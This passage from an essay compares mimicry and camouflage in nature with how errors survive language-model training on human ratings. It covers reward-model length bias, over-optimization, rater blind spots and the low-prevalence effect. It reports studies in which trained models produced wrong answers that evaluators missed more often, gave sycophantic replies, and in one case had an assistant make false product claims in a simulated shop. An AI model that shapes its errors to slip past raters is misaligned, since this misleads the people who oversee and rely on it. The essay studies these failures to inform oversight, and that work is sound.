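These plants and digital moths evolved disguises without intending to deceive anyone. This required only variation, inheritance and an inspector who missed some individuals more often than others. Training on ratings has close equivalents of all three, which leads to three predictions about language models.

The first prediction is that surviving errors should come to look like correct outputs in the respects that raters check. Wen and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since evaluators were less likely to catch the trained models' wrong answers. But the wrong programs also became harder to read, which makes them look less like good code. They are more like *Fritillaria* bulbs under heavy rocks, which escape collection because they take too much effort to dig out. A more direct test would be to check whether training makes wrong and correct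 outputs harder to tell apart using only what the raters could see.

The second prediction is that the surviving errors should differ between tasks and between groups of raters, just as the best-hidden grasshopper differs between burnt and unburnt ground. Egashira and colleagues' experiments support the general idea, because the habits their model learned depended on which word the automatic checker rewarded. Wen and colleagues also saw different errors in reading and programming, though the rewards for the two tasks differed too.

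A good test for groups of raters would be to train one copy of a model on nurses' ratings and another on accountants', then have both groups judge both copies. Each group should miss more of the errors made by the copy trained on its own ratings. None of the training experiments described so far made this comparison.

The third prediction is that hidden errors should make up a growing share of all errors as optimization pressure increases, though, as in the worked example, they need not keep becoming more common overall. The closest natural parallel is *Fritillaria*, which is better camouflaged where people collect it more heavily, but the evidence is only correlational.

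The evidence from language models is mixed. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, sycophancy rose with selection pressure where the reward model favored it, but wrongly approved programs did not become more common during Zhang's training runs. Wen and colleagues measured people's miss rates only before and after training, so their results support the predicted direction but can't show how the miss rate changes as pressure increases. Measuring that would require human judgments of the same model at several stages of training.

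### When the imitation becomes the real thing

Rye eventually became a crop. Farmers harvested and resowed it along with their wheat, which favored rye plants with large grains that stayed on the ear. When they took their wheat to places with colder winters and poorer soils, the rye grew better than the wheat, and in time they grew rye for its own sake. McElroy calls this an extreme case, since very few weeds become crops.

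The vetch in the lentil fields went through a similar process but remained a weed. A flat seed was enough to get it past the farmers' sorting, and a single gene could flatten the seed without making the plant any more useful. Rye, by contrast, got through the harvest because its grains were large and stayed on the plant, traits that also make a cereal worth growing.

For language models, this suggests that selecting answers by how they look should improve accuracy when being right is the easiest way to look right. A model can easily produce a confident tone without knowing the answer, but a program that passes a large and varied set of tests usually has to work. Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment fits this prediction, because accuracy rose once both models had the full story, even though the reward still came from a model's rating of how good the answer looked.

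## How exact must an imitation be to pass?

Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but the body shape and flight of a fly. A person with a little practice can tell them apart, yet the stripes still protect the fly. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) describes a 1935 experiment with inexperienced, lab-reared birds. The birds at first attacked bees, wasps and their mimics alike, but after meeting a wasp they avoided even fairly crude mimics.

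The persistence of crude mimics is a puzzle, because selection should have improved them long ago if a closer likeness always gave better protection. The answer matters for training on ratings because it suggests how closely a wrong answer must resemble a correct one before raters accept it.

### Why crude mimics survive

Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, reviewed eleven explanations and sorted them into four groups:

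- The mimic looks crude only to people. Venomous coral snakes in the southeastern United States have red, yellow and black rings, and harmless scarlet kingsnakes have the same colors in a different order. Selection acts on the proportion of red to black, but probably not on the order of the rings.
- The mimic can't evolve a better likeness, or hasn't had time to. It may lack the necessary genetic variation, or the imitated species may keep changing.
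- A better likeness would bring almost no extra protection. Biologists call this relaxed selection.
- A better likeness would have a cost. Spiders that closely resemble ants seem to be worse at escaping from predators that specialize in eating ants.

Kikuchi and Pfennig found the most support for relaxed selection. In many experiments, attacks fall as a mimic resembles the imitated species more closely, and then level off. For example, pigeons trained to avoid pictures of wasps avoided hoverflies with a 50% match as much as the wasps. The pictures were designed for human eyes, though, so the pigeons may have lacked information they would have in the wild. Larger hoverflies also tend to be better mimics, which makes sense if predators take more risks for a bigger meal.

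### A threshold for suspicion

Signal detection theory, which biologists often use to explain relaxed selection, describes an observer who must sort items that overlap in appearance. The observer rejects anything that looks suspicious beyond some threshold. A bird that attacks a wasp is like a rater who rejects a correct answer, and a bird that leaves a hoverfly alone is like a rater who accepts a wrong one.

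Suppose correct answers average 0 on a scale of suspicion and errors average 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If errors and correct answers are equally common, and accepting an error is as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, at 0.75. The observer then accepts 23% of the errors and rejects 23% of the correct answers.

If the errors look better and average only 0.5, the best threshold falls to 0.25. The observer now accepts 40% of the errors and rejects 40% of the correct answers. An observer who kept the old threshold of 0.75 would accept 60% of the errors. A reward model that stays fixed during training is closer to this second observer.

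The best threshold also depends on what each mistake costs. An item with suspicion x is e^(dx − d²/2) times as likely to come from the errors as from the correct answers, where d is the errors' average suspicion. Rejecting it is worthwhile when this ratio is greater than c, the cost of rejecting a correct answer divided by the cost of accepting a wrong one. The best threshold is therefore

d/2 + ln(c)/d

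If rejecting a correct answer is three times as costly as accepting a wrong one, the threshold for errors that average 1.5 rises from 0.75 to 1.48. The observer then rejects only 7% of correct answers but accepts 49% of errors. For errors that average 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.45 and 97% of them pass. (The threshold also rises when errors are rare.)

A looser threshold also makes a closer likeness less valuable. The table shows how often an observer with a fixed threshold accepts different kinds of error.

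| Average suspicion of the error | Accepted at threshold 0.75 | Accepted at threshold 1.48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 23% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 0 (looks just like a correct answer) | 77% | 93% |

Improving a fairly good likeness (0.5) to a perfect one (0) gains 17 percentage points under the strict threshold and only 9 under the loose one.

In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) tested how the penalty for attacking defended prey affected 30 people playing predators in a computer game. The prey were rectangles of blue and yellow pixels. Defended prey were about half blue, while harmless prey ranged from 20% to 80% blue. Attacking harmless prey earned a point. Attacking defended prey lost a point and triggered a wristband, which gave some players a mild electric shock and others only a vibration.

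The players who risked a shock let cruder mimics escape. The harmless prey they avoided were about 6 percentage points further from the defended prey's color balance than those the other players avoided. Evidence from animals is less consistent. In an experiment with great tits, making the defended prey more bitter did not significantly improve the mimics' survival. Pike and Burman suggest that a bitter taste may not be a severe enough penalty.

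The prediction for language models is that raters will accept cruder errors when wrongly rejecting a good answer has worse consequences for them, for instance if they have to justify every rejection in writing. This should apply mainly when raters accept or reject answers one at a time, because in a direct comparison they can choose the less suspicious answer without needing a threshold. With the figures above, they would choose the error over the correct answer 14% of the time if errors average 1.5, and 36% if errors average 0.5.

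### Copying the feature that counts

The threshold model combines everything about an item into one suspicion score. But an observer may give one feature far more weight than the rest, and then a mimic can pass if it is accurate in that feature, even if it is crude in all the others.

Kazemi and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, tested imperfect mimics using blue tits and artificial prey that differed in color, pattern and shape. After the birds had learned which prey to avoid, they avoided mimics that matched only in color about as much as perfect mimics. Mimics that matched only in pattern or only in shape got no protection.

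The birds could perceive color, pattern and shape, and they learned to use each one when it was tested separately. But they learned color faster, and once color was enough to tell the prey apart, they largely ignored the other two. Psychologists call this overshadowing. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* suggests that birds may rely less on pattern and shape because these look different from different distances and angles.

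Living insects provide only a few points on the scale from fly to wasp. To fill in the gaps for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (2025), Taylor, Watson and colleagues scanned real flies and wasps, calculated intermediate forms and printed them in color. They fixed the printed insects to the lids of small dishes in a wood near Cambridge, where wild great tits came to feed. Dishes marked with a fly contained a mealworm, and those marked with a wasp were empty. The birds showed no preference at first, but after three weeks 88% of the first dishes they opened were marked with flies.

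The researchers then added the intermediate forms, each with a mealworm inside. After about ten days, the birds were opening every kind of mimic before the wasps, including those that were 75% wasp, which look more like a common wasp to people than any living hoverfly does. The 75% mimics were still better protected than those that were 50% wasp or less.

This result is evidence against the idea that crude mimics survive because birds can't see the difference. But the conditions favored the birds, which could compare the insects side by side, had weeks of practice, and lost only a little time if they opened an empty dish. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a bird that avoids a crude mimic in the wild may be able to tell the difference but have too little reason to take the risk.

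They also found that mimics halfway between two wasp species were no better protected than mimics equally close to just one. In this experiment the birds became less selective over time, perhaps because the insects were so hard to tell apart that trying wasn't worth the effort.

To find out which features mattered, Taylor and colleagues trained 30 chicks to expect food with a fly and none with a wasp. The chicks pecked at everything, but typically hesitated for 1.28 seconds before a wasp and 0.86 seconds before a fly. When they were shown mixtures of the two, wasp-like color had the clearest effect on hesitation. Size also had some effect, even though the wasp and the fly differed by only 2 millimeters. Pattern and shape mattered less. The study also included mantises and spiders, some of which were fooled by much cruder likenesses.

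People also fall back on simple features when there is too much to learn. In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues (2019) had student volunteers hunt prey on a screen. One feature, such as shape, identified good prey perfectly, but it came in two, four or eight versions that players had to learn. Another, such as color, came in two versions and was right 78% of the time. With two shapes to learn, players relied almost entirely on shape. With eight, they relied more on color, although this meant making more mistakes.

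A rater who judges a lease summary, then a Python program, then medical advice is in a similar position. Each task has its own reliable checks, but a confident tone or a thorough-looking answer is easy to recognize in all three. Raters who cover many subjects should therefore rely more on such general features than specialists do. The experiment with on-screen prey makes this prediction plausible but did not test it on text.

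However, one feature isn't always enough. Some katydids, relatives of crickets, resemble leaves. *Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components* reports a field experiment in which this disguise worked only when the prey had both the color and the shape of a leaf. An invented reference might likewise need both a plausible journal and a plausible title to get past a rater.

### Which features earn reward?

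When a model is trained on ratings, an error has to get past the reward model as well as the raters, and the reward model may rely on fewer features than the raters do. The best-studied of these features is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD).

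On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers compared outputs of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the gain in score came from something other than length. The share was only 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a chosen length, which was longer than the model's usual answers. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, and they preferred answers from ordinary RLHF to the original model's 58% of the time. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The AI judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain these results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though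 answers picked this way were longer on average than those trained for length.

The reward model's bias toward longer answers did not come mainly from the human raters, who had chosen the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs. Yet the model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most pairs. The pairs it became confident about were mostly those where raters had preferred the longer answer, and most of its most confident mistakes also favored the longer answer.

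This looks a lot like overshadowing in the blue tits, because a feature that was easy to learn crowded out others that were harder. The similar outcome doesn't show that birds and reward models learn in the same way, but it does mean that a reward model can miss errors that its raters would notice. For example, it might give a high score to a long, wrong answer that a rater would reject.

Removing the length difference from the data had mixed results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On Stack, the same change led to shorter answers that the AI judges preferred to those from ordinary RLHF. These models are old and small, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current systems.

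Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked at a wider range of features. They used a language model to label 19 features of the responses in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then estimated how much each feature added to an open-source reward model's score. They compared this reward model with an earlier version not trained on the Anthropic data.

| Feature of the response | Points added, earlier version | Points added, after the Anthropic data |
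| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |

Training on human choices therefore made the reward model depend less on eloquence and more on what the developers wanted, but eloquence still affected its scores. If scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a 0.81-point lead wins 69% of comparisons.

In 26% of pairs, the reward model also gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. Some of these disagreements probably reflect noise in the human choices, since many of the paired responses were hard to tell apart.

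Revel and colleagues then had a language model rewrite a sample of the responses in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Making the rejected response more positive, or the chosen one less positive, raised the odds of a new disagreement by 12–13%. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, so eloquent responses may score well partly because they are better in other ways. The direct effect of style in this experiment was small.

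The evidence on confident tone concerns raters more than reward models. Hosking's crowdworkers overlooked the most errors in assertive outputs, so a reward model trained on judgments like theirs could learn to reward assertiveness, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Better than the real thing

Once a bird has decided to leave an insect alone, a closer imitation wouldn't protect the insect any more. But a reward model gives a score, and a higher score is always better, so an error that already looks as good as a correct answer can still score higher by looking even better.

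Something similar happens in orchids that attract male bees by imitating the scent of females. Kikuchi and Pfennig report that an unusual mixture of scents attracts the males more strongly than the scent of local females, apparently because males prefer females from elsewhere. The equivalent in a language model would be a wrong answer that is longer and more confident than a correct one. Hidden errors like this could score higher than correct answers, as in the second version of the worked example, instead of just matching them.

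### A prediction that could fail

The examples of weeds and digital moths suggested that surviving errors should come to resemble correct answers in the features that raters check. If resembling correct answers in those features is enough to pass, errors should resemble them only loosely in other features. Where more of a feature always raises the score, as with length in Singhal's experiments, errors should have at least as much of it as correct answers do.

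Testing this requires measuring both how much a mimic differs from the species it imitates and how differently observers respond to the two. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, a study of birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, separates these measurements. If selection is relaxed, the mimic should look clearly different but draw similar responses. For language models, researchers would measure how much wrong answers differ from correct ones in each feature, and separately how often raters approve of wrong and correct answers.

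A single before-and-after comparison could be misleading, because some features are easier to copy than others. *Mimetic accuracy and co-evolution of mimetic traits in ant-mimicking species* finds that, across more than 70 species, mimics resemble ants more closely in color and movement than in shape and size. According to the paper, color and behavior also vary more readily than body shape, so what predators check may not fully explain the pattern. Similarly, a base policy's errors would often match correct answers in style but not in substance even if no rater had judged them.

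A better test would change what the raters check. Researchers could train two copies of the same model on similar reports, telling the first copy's raters to check that every cited source exists and the second copy's raters to check the arithmetic. Among the reports that are still wrong after training, the first copy's should contain more arithmetic mistakes and the second copy's more invented sources. If the raters followed their instructions and both copies still ended up with the same mix of flaws, the prediction would fail.

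Wen and colleagues' programming experiment only partly fits the prediction. The wrong programs improved where evaluators tended to check, but they also became visibly harder to read. This is consistent with the prediction only if evaluators don't penalize unreadable code when the program passes their own tests, and the experiment didn't measure that separately.

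## Which errors survive once the judges learn?

The suspicion thresholds in the last section were for an observer who already knew what errors look like and how common they are. Predators have to learn this from the prey they meet, and raters from the outputs they judge. A reward model that stays fixed during training can't learn, so the errors that survive it should differ from those that survive raters who do.

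### Search images

Birds temporarily get better at spotting a kind of prey after they have found several examples of it. Biologists now call this improvement a search image, an idea the ecologist Luuk Tinbergen used in 1960 to explain the behavior of birds hunting insects in pinewoods. *III. Attention and The Search*, an account of this research, quotes his description of a "selective sieving operation on the visual stimuli", which is close to what psychologists mean by attention.

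Pietrewicz and Kamil tested the idea in 1979 by showing blue jays photographs of trees, some with a camouflaged moth on the bark. *Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation* (Troscianko, Nokelainen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jays improved over a run of one moth species but hardly improved when the run mixed two. General practice can't explain the difference, because the mixed runs gave the jays practice too.

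A later experiment with jays and artificial prey, *Limited attention*, suggests why mixing matters. Jays that switched between two prey types detected them as well as jays that didn't have to switch. But they detected prey less often when they had to look for both types at once, because their attention was divided.

People behave similarly, though switching seems to slow them down. Troscianko and colleagues built an online game in which players searched photographs for shore crabs, which vary a lot in color and pattern. The game showed the same crab several times in a row, then changed to another. Over about 40,000 captures, players got faster as a run went on. After a switch, they took 13% longer than on the previous crab if the new one was the same color type, and 28% longer if it was a different type. The runs varied in length, so players couldn't tell when a switch was coming, which may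 be why they slowed down and the jays did not.

The effect depends on how well hidden the target is. Players took 60% longer to find a well-camouflaged crab when it was new than when they had just seen it, but they found poorly camouflaged crabs slightly faster when the crabs were new. Bond and Kamil saw the same pattern in the jays that hunted their digital moths. The jays found 92% of the poorly camouflaged moths, whether or not a moth resembled the last one they had found. They found 76% of the best-camouflaged moths, and did worse the more a moth differed from the last one found.

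If this carries over to raters, someone who has just caught three invented references should become quicker to spot a fourth, and perhaps slower to spot a wrong sum. Obvious errors should be about as easy to spot as before. The game with crabs supports this prediction only indirectly, since reading a report involves much more than finding a shape.

### How search images favor rare forms

A predator that concentrates on the common form of its prey overlooks the rare one. The rare form then survives better and spreads until it is common enough for the predator to learn to spot it. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, which means that a form does better the rarer it is.

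Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally (2009), in *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, tested it in Tennessee with clay salamanders, some plain and some with a stripe along the back. They glued half a peanut under each one and put them out in trays of leaf litter. For six days they set out 45 of one form and 5 of the other, and on the seventh day 25 of each. Then they repeated the experiment with the proportions reversed.

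| Common form over the previous six days | Plain salamanders attacked on the test day | Striped salamanders attacked on the test day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 16 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Striped | 11 of 25 | 19 of 25 |

Birds attacked whichever form had been common, even though both were equally common on the test day. The advantage also switched to the other form within a day or two of the reversal. The experiment used a single site, and the researchers saw only blue jays, at least five of them, take the peanuts, so the attacks reflect the habits of a few birds. Fitzpatrick and colleagues didn't test whether search images were the cause, but they cite decades of similar results from other birds and foods.

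Variety can protect a whole group as well as its rarest members. In *Colour Polymorphism Protects Prey Individuals and Populations Against Predation* (Karpestam, Merilaita and Forsman, 2016), 70 people searched photographs for groups of 12 grasshoppers that included one, two, three or four color forms. They found 70% of the grasshoppers overall, and fewer when the group was more varied. Going from one form to two made the most difference. The researchers suggest this is because the attention available for each form falls from 100% to 50% at that step, then only to 33% with three forms and 25% with four.

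However, only the striped grasshoppers were clearly safer in mixed groups, and the forms that were already well hidden benefited least. The study varied the number of forms, not how rare each one was, so it supports the idea that divided attention protects prey but doesn't test whether rarity does.

Over many generations, this kind of selection should produce variety in a population that had little. Bond and Kamil's moths started out much alike, but after 100 generations of hunting by jays, their index of variety had nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.53. The comparison moths, bred according to a fixed formula, ended up less varied because being unusual didn't improve a moth's chances under the formula, just as it wouldn't with a judge that never learns.

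Real moths fit this pattern too. *Predator selection on phenotypic variability of cryptic and aposematic moths* compared 2,800 wing images from 82 species and found that camouflaged species vary more in their wing patterns than species with warning colors. A warning works only if predators recognize it, so a moth with warning colors gains by looking like the others.

This suggests two predictions about language models. Errors that raters overlook, like a wrong number in a table, should be varied, but only if the raters learn. Errors that raters mistake for something good should converge on whatever raters have learned to trust, such as a numbered list of sources.

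### When the common form does better

Rarity can also be a disadvantage. *The influence of density on frequency-dependent food selection* (Weale, Whitwell and Raison, 2000) compares four experiments in which wild birds ate artificial baits. Three used green and brown baits. Above 100 baits per square meter, birds in all three tended increasingly to take the rarer color disproportionately often. At low densities, birds in two of the three tended to favor the common color, and in the third they showed no such preference. In the fourth, the baits differed only by a red stripe, and the birds didn't discriminate between them.

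Fitzpatrick's salamanders were far below this density, at about one for every two square meters. An odd item probably stands out when many are in view together, but a bird that meets them one at a time has nothing to compare them with and relies on what it has learned to look for.

Raters usually see one or two outputs at a time, which is more like searching for scattered salamanders. If people respond as the birds did, showing raters many outputs at once should expose rare errors and protect common ones. For example, if a rater sees sixteen answers side by side, and fifteen give the notice period in a lease as three months while one gives it as one month, the odd answer is easy to notice. But if the fifteen all repeat the same mistake, the odd answer looks wrong even though it is correct.

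### Mimics that become too common

Mimicry also works better when it is rare, but for a different reason. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) explain the distinction with damselflies in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*. Some females are colored like males, which may help them avoid being pestered to mate. If they benefit because males mistake them for other males, the benefit depends on how many of them there are relative to real males. If they benefit because males have learned to look for the more common kind of female, it depends on how many there are relative to other females, and their resemblance to males is irrelevant.

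A mimic's disguise works only on predators that have experience with the imitated species, or whose ancestors did. In *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig tested this with plasticine snakes in the Carolinas and Arizona. They put three snakes at each site, one with the rings of a harmless kingsnake, one with the same colors in lengthwise stripes, and one plain brown. If predators ignored the pattern, a third of the attacks would fall on the ringed snake.

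According to the University of North Carolina's magazine Endeavors, only about 13% of attacks in Arizona were on ringed snakes where venomous coral snakes lived, compared with about 50% outside the coral snakes' range. In North Carolina, the share outside the range was about 65%, so predators outside the range in both states seemed to prefer ringed snakes. On one Arizona mountain, predators behaved differently at sites no more than about three miles apart.

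That experiment, published in 2001, compared places with and without the imitated species. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, looked at how common that species was. They put out 500 paper copies of a butterfly that is probably distasteful, and 500 of its mimic, in two forests.

| Site | Imitated butterflies recorded for each mimic | Attacks on the imitated butterfly | Attacks on the mimic |
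| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa Rica | 1.6 | 30 of 500 | 56 of 500 |
| Ecuador | 84 | 10 of 500 | 9 of 500 |

Birds in Costa Rica attacked the mimic nearly twice as often as the butterfly it imitates, while birds in Ecuador treated the two alike. But the forests differ in other ways, including their bird communities, and Ecuador had so few attacks that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. There is also no fixed ratio of mimics to models at which mimicry fails. In a 1960 experiment with starlings and bitter mealworms, the mimics still had some protection when they made up 60% of the prey.

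For a language model, correct answers play the role of the imitated species. Raters trust precise figures because they are usually right, and that trust should weaken as wrong ones become more common. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, most of the trained assistant's claims that a product had a feature were false. A customer who kept buying products that lacked the promised features would stop believing such claims. But the ratings used in training came before anyone could find out which claims were false, so nothing stopped the false ones from spreading.

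### People miss what they rarely see

An error can be rare compared with other errors, which is what matters for search images, or rare among everything a rater sees. It is well documented that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare in the second sense. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers in a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

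Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers watching for hazards. The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of searches with common targets and feedback on accuracy, which also caused more false alarms. Larger rewards for finding the rarer targets help too, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than how much it was worth.

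The older of the two main explanations is that people raise their threshold, demanding more evidence before they report a target they don't expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes consistent support for this shift and notes that feedback affects it. People who learn after each search whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a target, since nearly all their "nothing there" answers turn out to be correct. Without feedback the shift is often weaker, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, with people beginning to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category.

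The newer explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. Participants got no feedback, and the threshold explanation predicts a weaker effect without it, so both explanations could be right under different conditions.

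Raters read long series of mostly good outputs, and those series get longer as models improve. Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively found that programmers fixed fewer silent defects once a correct task had followed a visible failure, which also suggests that good outputs can make people less likely to catch later errors. But raters don't search for letters, and they often have to judge several qualities at once.

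### How the threshold moves as errors get rarer

The suspicion scale makes it possible to calculate how much a rational rater would change. As before, correct answers average 0, errors average 1.5 and both have a standard deviation of 1. If p is the share of items that are errors, the best threshold is

d/2 + ln(c(1 − p)/p)/d

where d is 1.5 and c is the cost of rejecting a correct answer divided by the cost of accepting a wrong one. When half the items are errors and the costs are equal, the threshold is 0.75. When 5% are errors, it moves to 2.71. The rater sees exactly as well as before, but now 89% of the errors pass.

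| Errors among 1,000 items | Best threshold | Share of errors that pass | Errors that pass | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.75 | 23% | 113 | 113 |
| 200 | 1.67 | 57% | 114 | 38 |
| 50 | 2.71 | 89% | 44 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.81 | 99% | 10 | 0 |

Reducing the errors from 500 to 200 doesn't reduce the number that get past the rater. Reducing them further does, but by then the rater contributes almost nothing. With 50 errors, the best threshold leads to about 48 wrong verdicts, compared with 50 if the rater approved everything unread.

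A rater who kept the old threshold of 0.75 would accept only 11 of those 50 errors, but would also reject 215 correct answers. That would be worthwhile if accepting an error were 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. It may well be for medical or legal advice, but raters will weigh errors that heavily only if their instructions or pay reflect it.

The calculation assumes that raters know how common errors are. Raters who never learn the correct answers may not realize that errors have become rare, so their threshold may hardly change. The calculation also doesn't cover direct comparisons, though raters who compare two answers can still lose focus.

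Errors had not become rarer in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so the rising miss rate there probably had a different cause. In ordinary training, where accuracy does improve, raters would miss a larger share of the errors both because the remaining ones would look better and because raters would be less inclined to suspect them.

### A judge that can't learn

A fixed reward model can't learn to recognize errors it has missed or change its threshold for flagging them, so if it gives a high score to a kind of error, it keeps doing so however common the error becomes. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while the quality of the outputs falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

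*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study that used a second "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, fitted simple curves to this. For best-of-N selection, the change in the gold score is

d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. At first the α term dominates and quality improves. The gold score peaks when d is α/2β and returns to its starting value when d is twice that, at four times the divergence. If the score peaked at best of 16, the whole gain would be gone at about best of 4,200. For reinforcement learning the curve is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons.

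In that study the gold model also supplied the comparisons, so the reward model had no human blind spots to learn. All the over-optimization came from differences between the reward model and the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* made the setting more realistic by flipping a quarter of the labels at random. Training several reward models and relying on the more pessimistic scores then prevented most of the over-optimization in best-of-N selection. Unlike random flips, which differ between examples, a shared blind spot would affect every model in the ensemble.

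Training on human ratings can reward wrong answers in two ways. The reward model may give a high score to a long, wrong answer that raters would reject. The raters themselves may also approve a wrong answer, such as one that misstates a notice period.

### What fresh feedback can teach

Developers can close the first gap by showing raters the trained model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on their judgments. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 give early evidence that this works. In one comparison, the researchers collected all the judgments at the start of training instead of throughout. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained on too little of the behavior it later had to score. The researchers concluded that people need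 to give feedback while the system is learning.

In that comparison the judgments came from the game's real score, so the judge had no blind spots. Fresh ratings from people would correct the errors that people notice in the new outputs, but would also give the reward model new examples of errors that people approve of. After several rounds, the reward model might predict the raters almost perfectly, and its remaining errors would be ones the raters make themselves.

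The second gap closes only if the raters themselves learn. New guidelines can give them a search image. For example, raters who are warned that the model has started inventing court cases know to look for them. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they added white lines to the robot's scene, which made a known trick visible. If raters have limited attention, as jays do, each new warning should also make the others slightly less effective.

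Suppose an attractive error scores 1.2 when raters miss it and 0 when they catch it, while a correct answer scores 1. If raters catch a share q of these errors, the error scores 1.2(1 − q) on average, which is more than 1 only when q is below one sixth. The error therefore spreads at first, but becomes less common once raters learn to catch more than one in six.

Now suppose raters learn from experience, so that q rises by 5 percentage points for each 1% of outputs that contain the error. Ignoring the KL penalty, the error settles at 3.3% of outputs. Three unrelated errors of this kind would each settle at that rate, for a total of 10%. Errors that are rated only as highly as correct answers when missed become less common whenever raters catch any of them, until they are too rare for raters to learn to spot.

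A fixed reward model produces no such balance. If two hidden errors start out equally common and score 1.2 and 1.3, the ratio of the second to the first grows as e^(0.1k), where k is the optimization pressure. The second is 2.7 times as common at k = 10 and 20 times as common at k = 30, and nothing in the calculation favors the rarer one.

Judges can also learn too late. The accuracy of Bond and Kamil's jays rose and fell in a cycle of about ten generations, presumably because the birds kept focusing on common features that then became rare. Retraining a reward model also takes time, so errors could rise and fall between rounds. None of the training experiments described so far measured people's miss rates over successive rounds of fresh feedback, so this is still a prediction.

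### The objection from lost variety

RLHF usually makes a model's outputs less varied, which seems to contradict the idea that selection by raters preserves a mix of rare errors. In an extreme case, Chandna and colleagues' reproduction of the reading experiment, the trained models nearly always chose the same letter. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, GRPO without a KL penalty also reduces variety, because it favors whichever accepted answer is already most common.

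The objection is right for ordinary training against a fixed reward model. Such training has no negative frequency dependence, so there is no reason to expect a stable mix. The KL penalty preserves some of the base policy's variety, but it does not protect rare errors more than other outputs. The moths also gained new mutations in every generation, whereas training mostly reweights what the base policy can already produce. It is therefore reasonable to expect a stable mix of rare errors only where the judges keep adapting.

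Less varied mistakes may even help raters who can learn. People found more grasshoppers when all 12 looked alike, and a model that always makes the same mistake gives raters many chances to recognize it. The repetition doesn't help if nobody in the group knows enough to see that it's a mistake, or if the mistake is too well hidden for raters to learn, like the moth that replaced every other type in Bond and Kamil's earlier experiment. Another new moth in that experiment was about as hard to find as the existing three, and the population settled into a stable mix of four.

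### Which errors should disappear, persist or return

If these arguments hold for language models, whether an error survives depends on whether the judge can learn to recognize it and keeps encountering it.

| Expected fate | Kind of error | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disappears | Errors that raters already notice | Every round penalizes them |
| Disappears after retraining | Errors that raters would reject but the reward model likes, such as padding | Fresh ratings correct the reward model |
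| Becomes rare | Common errors with a recognizable pattern, such as a stock invented reference | Raters learn the pattern, but stop noticing it when it is rare |
| Persists | Errors that raters can't see or don't know enough to recognize | More examples teach them nothing |
| Persists at a low level | Unrelated slips, such as one wrong figure in a long table | There is no pattern to learn, and rarity lowers suspicion |
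| Returns | Errors that an old guideline or an old set of ratings used to catch | The judge no longer looks for them |
| Returns in a new form | Attractive errors that raters caught by a surface feature | Training still rewards whatever made the error attractive |

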